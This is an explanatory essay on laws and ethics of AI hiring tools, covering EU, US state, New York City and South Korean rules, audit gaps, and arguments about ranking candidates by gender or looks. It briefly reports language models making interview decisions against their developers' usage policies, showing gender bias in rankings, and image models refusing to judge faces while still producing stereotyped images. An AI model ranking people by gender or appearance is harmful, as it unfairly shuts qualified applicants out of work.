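The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work has applied since February 2025. It covers job applicants as well as employees, and CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists emotion recognition during recruitment as an example. A tool that rates a candidate's anger or enthusiasm from her voice in a video interview is therefore illegal in the EU. The ban applies only to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it doesn't cover a program that looks for enthusiasm in a written cover letter.

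The Act's ban on emotion recognition may not cover tools that score personality, such as Retorio's. The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions, and conscientiousness is neither. A tool that rated attractiveness would also fall outside the ban. Both kinds of tool would still be high-risk if an employer used them to select candidates, but the duties for high-risk tools don't apply yet.

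The Act separately restricts biometric categorisation, which means sorting people into groups by their bodies or behaviour. It bans using this to infer someone's race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership or sexual orientation, and classifies its use to infer ethnic origin or health as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that the high-risk category for biometric categorisation covers only the sensitive characteristics protected by Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which don't include gender. For example, a program that infers customers' gender from the way they type in order to personalise advertising isn't high-risk under this category. Sorting people by clothes or accessories, including scarves, doesn't count as biometric categorisation.

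A program that reads gender from Joanna's interview video would therefore break no rule on biometric categorisation. The employer would still break equal-treatment law if it used her gender against her, and from December 2027 the program would be classed as high-risk because it is a recruitment tool.

Gender bias is easier to test for than ethnic bias because EU law doesn't classify gender as sensitive data. The law normally prohibits processing sensitive data such as ethnicity, which prevents developers from checking how a tool treats ethnic groups. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. In July 2026 the EU extended this exception from developers of high-risk systems to the employers who use them, and to developers and users of other AI systems. An employer needs the exception to compare Black women with white women, but can compare women with men under ordinary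 data protection rules.

To use the exception, an employer must show that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be adequate. It must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, and it can't give other parties access to them. These conditions protect applicants' privacy but make an independent audit difficult. Researchers who wanted to repeat the pymetrics study with European ethnicity data couldn't use the exception to obtain the records from the vendor. The exception also doesn't require employers to look for bias.

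### Decisions without a human

Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer can still fully automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the applicant explicitly consents. If the employer relies on contract or consent, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result.

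The exception for contracts may be wide. European data protection authorities accept in their guidance that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need to shortlist automatically.

In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in *SCHUFA* that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that ranks candidates. If employers in the EU rejected everyone below a vendor's cutoff without reading their applications, as pymetrics' clients probably did, both the vendor and the employer might have to justify the rejections.

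In a second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that a company must give a person an intelligible account of the procedure it actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. It suggested that the company could explain how far different data would have changed the result. Joanna, for example, might learn whether she would have passed without the fourteen-month gap. This is close to a paired audit of one person, although she would have to know which detail to ask about.

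### New York City's audits

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

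The audit must report a selection rate and an impact ratio for women and men, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor reports each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scored above the median. The summary must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men can publish that result and keep using the tool, though anyone who sued under discrimination law could use the result as evidence.

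For sex, a published audit therefore reports only two rates and a ratio. An audit of the pymetrics records in this form would give women an impact ratio of 0.99 without showing the 17 positions that disadvantaged them.

The scoring rate also gives little information about who ranks at the very top. If 1,000 people apply and the recruiter calls the top 20, the rate shows whether women are as likely as men to score above the median, which puts them in the top 500. An audit based on the median could therefore miss much of an advantage like the one GPT-4o gave women at the very top of the Mexican nursing list.

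### Why pooled data hide a biased job

The city's rules allow an auditor to combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. This helps small employers, who may have too few applicants for a meaningful test, but a large employer's results can outweigh a small one's.

Suppose the vendor of the pump manufacturer's software pools 100,000 applications, half from women. At the pump company, 100 women and 300 men applied, and the tool selected 30% of the women and 60% of the men. Everywhere else it selected 50% of both. The pooled rates are:

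women: (30 + 24,950) ÷ 50,000 = 49.96%

men: (180 + 24,850) ÷ 50,000 = 50.06%

The impact ratio is 0.998, and the pump company can publish it, although its own ratio is 0.5. The two ratios differ this much even though the tool doesn't favour women anywhere else.

In the pymetrics data, the impact ratio for Black applicants varied by type of work. Bommasani and colleagues report a ratio of 0.94 in sales positions but 0.65 in architecture and engineering, though the second figure comes from only eight positions.

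Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Dunham that "the legal exposure sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor". *Mobley v. Workday* may expose vendors too, but the hiring firm's own exposure is a good reason for it to ask for its own figures for each job rather than accept the vendor's average.

### Who complies

Few employers seem to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and candidate notices the law requires. They found 18 reports and 13 notices.

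That doesn't prove the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided theirs don't "substantially assist" a decision, a judgment employers make themselves and don't have to explain. The researchers call the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one the law doesn't cover.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% didn't reach the right department.

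Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because a candidate who hasn't received a notice usually can't know that a tool scored her. The fines are also low, at $500 to $1,500 per violation.

### Illinois and California

Illinois has regulated AI in video interviews since 2020. An employer that uses AI to analyse a recorded interview must tell the applicant beforehand, explain in general terms what the software evaluates, and get her consent. It must delete the video within 30 days if she asks. Employers that rely only on the software to choose whom to interview in person must report the race and ethnicity of those who pass and fail. They don't have to report gender, so the state can't use these reports to see whether the software disadvantages women.

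A broader Illinois law, in effect since January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, even if they didn't intend it, and requires them to tell applicants that they use AI. It also bans using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected traits. The law doesn't mention other proxies, but an AI that penalizes women's colleges or career gaps could still violate it if the effect is discriminatory.

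California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, make clear that the state's discrimination law covers automated decision systems. They warn that software that analyses facial expressions or tone of voice may discriminate by gender, among other traits. Employers must keep the system's data for four years, which gives a rejected applicant's lawyer records to examine.

The regulations make an employer's bias testing relevant in court, including how recent and thorough it was and what the employer did about the results, but they don't require testing. An employer that found a gap and ignored it would look worse than one that fixed it. It is less clear whether it would also look worse than one that never tested, and that uncertainty may discourage some employers from testing.

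In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted separate rules for companies that use automated systems in significant decisions, including hiring. Companies have until January 2027 to comply. The rules cover systems that replace or substantially replace human judgment. Employers must give notice, explain the system's logic on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. A ranking that a recruiter properly reviews would probably fall outside these rules.

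### Colorado's retreat

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI. It would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", but it never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing that the term was unconstitutionally vague (CFO Dive). On April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily barred enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed a replacement on May 14. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, 2026, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*).

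The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences hiring decisions, including by ranking or scoring, from January 1, 2027. An employer must post a notice that it uses such a tool. If the employer rejects someone, it has 30 days to describe the tool's part in the decision and explain how to request further details, including the tool's name and developer and the categories and sources of personal data it used.

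A rejected applicant can correct factual errors in those data and request a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the relevant evidence, have the authority to overturn the decision and not default to the software's output. This standard is stricter than most definitions of human oversight. But the right to correct data doesn't cover scores or predictions. Joanna could correct a wrong employment date, but she couldn't use this right to change a score of 0.49 that the tool had based on the correct date.

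The new law doesn't require anyone to tell her whether women in general score lower. The developer must describe the tool's known limitations to the employer but doesn't have to test for bias, so it may have nothing to report.

The law also has gaps in coverage. It excludes "search" from the decisions it regulates but doesn't define the word, so a company that sells software for finding candidates on professional networks might argue that its rankings are search results. It exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, provided they don't produce a score, ranking or similar inference that influences the decision.

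Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review rules, normally after giving the company 60 days to fix a violation. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the work and assumed it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. Applicants can still sue under the state's existing discrimination law. The bill helps them in those suits because a vendor can be liable along with the employer, according to its share of the fault, and neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other.

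### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and lists hiring among "high-impact" uses of AI. Businesses that provide such systems must manage risks, arrange human oversight and be able to explain results. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Korean civil society groups object that the Act protects "users", which they say covers companies that use an AI system, such as recruiters, but not the people it judges, such as rejected applicants. Applicants have a clearer right under the country's data protection law. Since March 2024, it has let people refuse some fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, or ask for them to be explained. As in the EU, the right is weaker if a person takes part in the decision.

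### What AI companies allow

Employers that build a ranking tool on a commercial language model must also follow the developer's usage policy. These policies can affect whether a law applies. Colorado exempts general chatbots from its rules if nobody markets or configures them for decisions such as hiring and if an acceptable-use policy prohibits using their output for those decisions.

The policies of three leading AI companies cover hiring. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. Google's generative AI policy, as revised in December 2024, barred automated decisions made without human supervision that harm people's rights in employment and other high-risk fields. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 listed résumé screening and hiring tools as high-risk uses that require review by a qualified professional and disclosure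 that AI was involved. But those requirements applied to output that reaches consumers, not to dealings between businesses, so it is unclear whether they cover a recruiter's internal ranking of candidates.

None of the three rules prohibited ranking candidates. An employer can meet a human-review requirement by having a recruiter look at the ranked list, and recruiters tend to accept its order.

OpenAI's policy went further on faces. It barred inferring emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and barred classifying people by their personal traits or biometric data, including to infer sensitive attributes. Rating applicants' personalities from their photographs would seem to break the second rule. Inferring their gender would break it too if gender counts as a "sensitive attribute", a term the policy didn't define.

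Developers' usage policies bind customers by contract, but the models don't reliably refuse requests that violate them. In the audits, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all made interview decisions when researchers asked them to. Developers also can't easily tell whether a recruiter reads the model's answers before rejecting anyone. If an employer runs an open model such as Qwen or Gemma on its own computers, the developer doesn't see the requests.

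## Is it wrong to rank people by gender or looks if that predicts success?

It is usually wrong for an employer to rank people by gender, even if gender predicts performance, unless gender is part of the job itself. The practice does harm even when the prediction is accurate, and much of that harm comes from many employers acting on the same prediction. Looks are a harder question because people disagree about when appearance is part of a job, and because people have some control over how they look.

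### The argument from prediction

Suppose the pump manufacturer has honest records of its engineers' work. On a 100-point measure of performance, the men average 72 and the women 70, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. The case for putting gender into the ranking goes like this:

1. An employer may prefer the applicants it expects to do best.
2. Gender improves the employer's forecast of who will do best.
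3. An employer may use any true information that improves this forecast.
4. The employer may therefore use gender.

The same reasoning applies to looks if attractive people sell more or please customers more. Economists call the practice statistical discrimination, which means judging a person partly by her group's average. People can do it without disliking women. In *The Ethics and Etiquette of Statistical Discrimination*, a blogger endorses a reader's view that such inference is "simply rational", though good manners may require people to keep it to themselves.

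Nearly everyone accepts that employers may look for the best candidate. Mason and Minerva (2020), in *Should the Equality Act 2010 Be Extended to Prohibit Appearance Discrimination?*, note that this benefits everyone in one respect, because it tends to produce better goods and services. An employer that ignores a useful signal will make more hiring mistakes, which will also harm its customers and other staff. But it is hard to decide what counts as "best" when customers' prejudices affect who sells most.

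How much does gender improve the forecast? With these figures, a man picked at random would outperform a woman picked at random about 56% of the time, so gender alone is little better than a coin toss. It adds even less once the employer knows something about the person. If applicants take a work test marked on the same scale, the best estimate of each one's performance is:

estimate = r × test score + (1 − r) × group average

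Here r is the test's reliability, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect). If Joanna Pryce and John both score 80, the estimates are 75 for her and 76 for him when r is 0.5, and 79.0 and 79.2 when r is 0.9. An employer that gains a lot from knowing an applicant's gender probably has a poor test, and could recover most of the lost accuracy by improving the test.

Joanna might object that she isn't the average woman. But no applicant is average, and employers also rely on averages when they favour graduates of a good engineering school. Using an average can't be wrong in itself, or employers could hardly use any qualification at all. If gender is different, the reason must be where the average came from or what happens when employers act on it. The argument for ranking by gender therefore depends on the claim that an employer may use any true information.

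### True records of an unjust past

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman separates two ways in which injustice gets into data. The first makes the data false. If managers rate women lower than men for equal work, the records understate women's ability, and correcting them makes the forecast more accurate. An employer who cares only about accuracy should want that correction.

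Accurate data can also reflect injustice. Hellman imagines a life insurer that charges Amy more because her partner abuses her. Abused women are more likely to die within the year, so the price is accurate, but it adds to the harm the abuse has done her. Hellman argues that there is a moral reason against an action that would compound an earlier injustice. If the pump company's women score two points lower because managers gave them fewer chances to lead projects, a program that marks women down compounds that injustice.

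The company may answer that it didn't create the injustice and can't be sure what caused the gap. Hellman replies that an actor has to go by the best evidence available, and that an employer chooses its criteria knowing the background. But she concedes that other reasons can override the reason not to compound injustice. In another of her examples, Aliyah lacks skills because the state underfunded her school. An employer's need for those skills may well outweigh the reason to hire her, and the principle may help only candidates who fall just short of their rivals.

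The concession matters less for gender. Aliyah lacks the skills, but Joanna may have led every project she could. If the program marks Joanna down, it does so because of what happened to other women.

Hellman (2017), in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, traces the idea to *Local 189, United Papermakers v. United States*, a 1969 case in which a federal appeals court barred a seniority system that effectively kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs. A seniority list can accurately record where people have worked and for how long, and still perpetuate past exclusion.

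Benjamin Eidelson, a law professor at Harvard, argues in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021) that it is harmful for advantages to follow a visible trait such as race or gender, however the pattern arose. The objection would hold even if an employer could know exactly who would perform best, because hiring those people would extend the pattern.

Eidelson adds that real forecasts make this worse. A future star from a disadvantaged group tends to have less in common with past stars, so her success is harder to predict. As a result, people from these groups are even scarcer among the "best bets" than among the actual best performers.

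Eidelson's account is easier to apply to software, because a vendor can observe a pattern but can rarely establish the history behind each correlation. But it gives Joanna rights because helping her changes the pattern, whether or not the company wronged her personally. Hellman's account better explains why she has a grievance of her own. Eidelson's account also depends on results. In his example, a bank's looser lending rules would lead many poorer Black borrowers to default, leaving them worse off than if they had never borrowed, so his argument would favour the stricter rules.

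### Predictions that come true because employers act on them

A woman who expects employers to rate her lower because of her gender has less reason to prepare for the job. Suppose a specialist course costs £20,000 in fees and lost wages, and an engineering job would be worth £50,000 more to her than her next best option. If the course gives her a 60% chance of the job, its expected value is £30,000 and she should take it. If a ranking tool cuts that chance to 30%, the expected value falls to £15,000, which is less than the course costs.

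Employers can only partly judge such training from a résumé. As fewer women take the course, the average woman who applies is less well prepared, the gap in the records widens, and the next version of the tool marks women down further. Eidelson, drawing on earlier work by economists and lawyers, counts this cycle among the main harms of letting advantage follow a visible trait. Women in this cycle change their plans before they apply, unlike in the feedback loop where the pool shrinks because software selects too few of them.

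If only one company stopped ranking candidates by gender, the number of women who train as engineers would barely change, and the company would be at a disadvantage to its competitors. This is a reason for a rule that binds all employers. Hellman reaches the same conclusion about the insurer, which could lose customers if it alone charged Amy the ordinary price. Many US states have passed laws that bar insurers from basing prices on whether a customer has been abused.

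### What sorting by gender expresses

In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Hellman argued that it is wrong to draw distinctions that demean people by treating them as having a lower standing than others. The employer's motive doesn't settle whether a distinction is demeaning, so a manager who ranks women last for purely financial reasons may still demean them.

Defenders of prediction can reply that a number inside a program expresses nothing, especially if no one knows it is there. That seems right about a model that has learned, unnoticed, to mark down candidates for playing softball. The reply is much less convincing if the company chose to include gender as an input, since it then adopted a policy of treating women as the worse risk. Hellman thinks explicit sorting by sex is more likely to demean than a neutral rule with unequal effects, and that this is a reason for the law to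 treat explicit sorting more strictly.

A hidden weight is better judged by the harm it does. In *Private Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2006) holds that discrimination is bad because of its consequences, which count for more the worse off the victims are. On this view, a penalty no one noticed can be as bad as an announced one if it keeps women out of the same jobs.

### One judgement at many employers

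A program that marks down softball can keep Joanna out of every company that uses it, while a manager who dislikes softball players can keep her out of only one. The shared pymetrics models can likewise exclude a candidate from every company that uses them.

A single program is easier to test and correct than the hundred managers it replaces, some of whom are bigots. Its vendor could also argue that if the forecast is right, every company has the same good reason to reject an engineer it ranks low. But a weak forecast makes many mistakes, and companies that share it will wrongly reject the same people. Each company uses it only to save some money, which may justify one rejection but is a weak reason to shut a capable engineer out of her occupation.

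A program that marked down people with a certain kind of photograph would raise the same problem, even if those people belonged to no legally protected group. Having more vendors might not solve it, because programs trained on similar data may reject similar people.

### Is judging by looks wrong in the same way?

Lookism is discrimination by appearance. The philosopher Andrew Mason thinks only some of it works the way racial discrimination does. In *The scourge of lookism*, he cites the economist Daniel Hamermesh's estimate that, in the United States, women with above-average looks earn 12% more than women with below-average looks, and that the gap for men is 17%. These gaps don't prove wrongdoing, since looks may help people do some jobs. But many of the beliefs behind them are false. People associate heavier bodies with laziness, short men with aggression and facial scars with nastiness,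 and Mason argues the evidence doesn't support these links.

In three respects, looks differ from gender or race:

- People choose some of their appearance, such as tattoos. Mason doubts that this makes rejection fair if customers wrongly take tattoos as a sign of aggression.
- A company may have values that affect appearance. Mason sees nothing wrong with one that opposes pressure on women to wear make-up and asks its staff not to wear any.
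- Children inherit looks less reliably than race, and unattractive people don't live in segregated neighbourhoods. Eidelson's argument about patterns may therefore be weaker for looks, and he leaves open whether it extends beyond race and gender.

Looks are also hard to separate from gender. In *Lookism*, Gulati, Lepri and Oliver (2024) asked 2,748 people to rate faces with and without a beauty filter. They rated the women as more attractive but the men as more intelligent, and the gap in perceived intelligence was wider with the filter. An employer that used ratings like these as a neutral measure of how people come across would reintroduce gender into its rankings.

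Mason and Minerva would add appearance to the nine characteristics that Britain's Equality Act protects. Critics object that nobody can define attractiveness objectively. Mason and Minerva reply that a court needs to know only whether the employer held someone's looks against them without a job-related reason. A more practical objection is that few people want to claim in public that others find them ugly. In *The Beauty Bias* (2010), the law professor Deborah Rhode, whom Mason and Minerva cite, reported that US cities and counties with such laws received between zero and nine complaints a year and that Michigan received about thirty. Such a law would probably work mostly as a warning to employers. It might work better against software, because a paired audit doesn't need any applicant to complain.

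### Reading character from faces

Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson are among the scholars who charge that face-scoring software has revived physiognomy, the supposed art of reading character from the face. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) traces the practice from ancient Greece through Cesare Lombroso, the nineteenth-century criminologist who claimed to recognise born criminals by their features, to the Nazis' use of facial measurements to classify people.

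Even if faces predict careers slightly, that correlation doesn't make a face evidence of character. Defenders can point out that Lombroso's claims were false, whereas modern researchers test their programs on new photographs and report the errors. But critics whom Datta and colleagues cite argue that the cues behind such predictions often come from self-presentation, which varies between cultures.

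Whether the charge holds therefore depends on what a vendor says its score means. A vendor that labels a number "conscientiousness" is claiming, as physiognomists did, that appearance reveals character. A vendor that says only that people with similar photographs tended to get promoted avoids that claim, but it then has to explain why an employer should keep favoring people who look like them.

A model's refusal to judge faces is weak evidence that it has no stereotypes about them. Datta and colleagues showed image models from OpenAI and Google pairs of faces and asked which person was more likely to be gay, and both models refused more than 90% of the time. But when the researchers asked the models to make a face look gay or straight, Google's almost always complied and OpenAI's usually did. Other programs could tell the "gay" images from the "straight" ones with 83% to 88% accuracy, compared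 with 50% for guessing.

### An actor, a shop and a balanced team

Few people would object to a director casting a woman as Lady Macbeth. Playing a woman is the job, so the director isn't using gender to predict success. The argument from prediction applies if a producer prefers a prettier actress because she will sell more tickets.

Wisniewska (2024), in *Merit and Reaction Qualifications*, discusses a record label that chooses between two equally talented singers and signs the better-looking one. She considers the procedure fair, though not beyond criticism, because people generally understand that looks are part of a pop singer's job and singers can prepare for that. If the public's idea of beauty required white skin, the label would in effect be choosing by race, and the procedure would be unfair. Software that ranks actors by how well they match a written role raises the same concern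 if the role's description includes more about race or beauty than the story needs.

In a hardware shop whose customers trust men's advice about tools, John would sell more than Joanna, even if she knew more. Philosophers call this advantage a reaction qualification, because its value comes from how other people respond. Mason and Minerva accept that being a man would then be a qualification, in the sense that it helps someone do the job well. But they argue that employers should disregard such qualifications when they rest on prejudice. Being a woman is a legitimate qualification for work in a refuge for abused women, because their wish to talk to a woman isn't a prejudice.

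Wisniewska reaches a similar conclusion by separating doing the job from serving the employer's goals. A salesman who blackmailed customers might sell a great deal, but nobody would call him better qualified. She asks whether applicants could reasonably expect a given standard, and whether it breaks the community's norms against discrimination, as a preference for male sales staff does.

The two approaches differ on hiring good-looking sales staff. Mason has argued that hiring them to please customers is usually unfair to other applicants. Wisniewska's test would depend on whether people see looks as part of the job, and few places have a norm against lookism strong enough to override that view. Mason's position seems better here, because otherwise employers could make a preference fair by following it until everyone expected it. It is harder to apply, since someone has to find out why customers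 have these preferences. Mason and Minerva would make the employer prove that these preferences don't come from prejudice.

The shop's owner may say that she can't afford to educate her customers. That cost is real, and the insurer faces the same problem. But if every hardware shop had to ignore the preference, customers couldn't switch to one that catered to it.

Finally, a recruiter at the pump company has a team of eleven men and one woman, and wants the software to show each candidate's gender so she can balance the team. Eidelson argues that allowing this is consistent with forbidding gender as a predictor, because bans on discrimination and voluntary efforts to include more women both aim to break up the pattern. Balancing also needn't mean hiring weaker people. The philosopher Michael Philips describes several forms of preferential hiring that avoid this.

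A lot depends on why the recruiter wants balance. If she thinks a woman would calm the team's arguments, she is predicting Joanna's temperament from her gender, which is statistical discrimination again. If she wants to open up an occupation that few women enter, Eidelson's argument supports her. It gives less support to a hospital that wants more men on a mostly female nursing team, because men as a group don't hold the lower-status jobs. Hiring them might still weaken the idea that nursing is women's work.

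Even a good reason to seek a balanced list doesn't justify showing gender beside every name from the start, because everyone who opens the list would see it, including a colleague who thinks women make poor engineers. The recruiter could first learn only that her search returned two women among forty candidates, and widen it. If she needs to know who the women are, she can find out after she has decided which candidates are good enough for the job and checked that the law lets her use the information.
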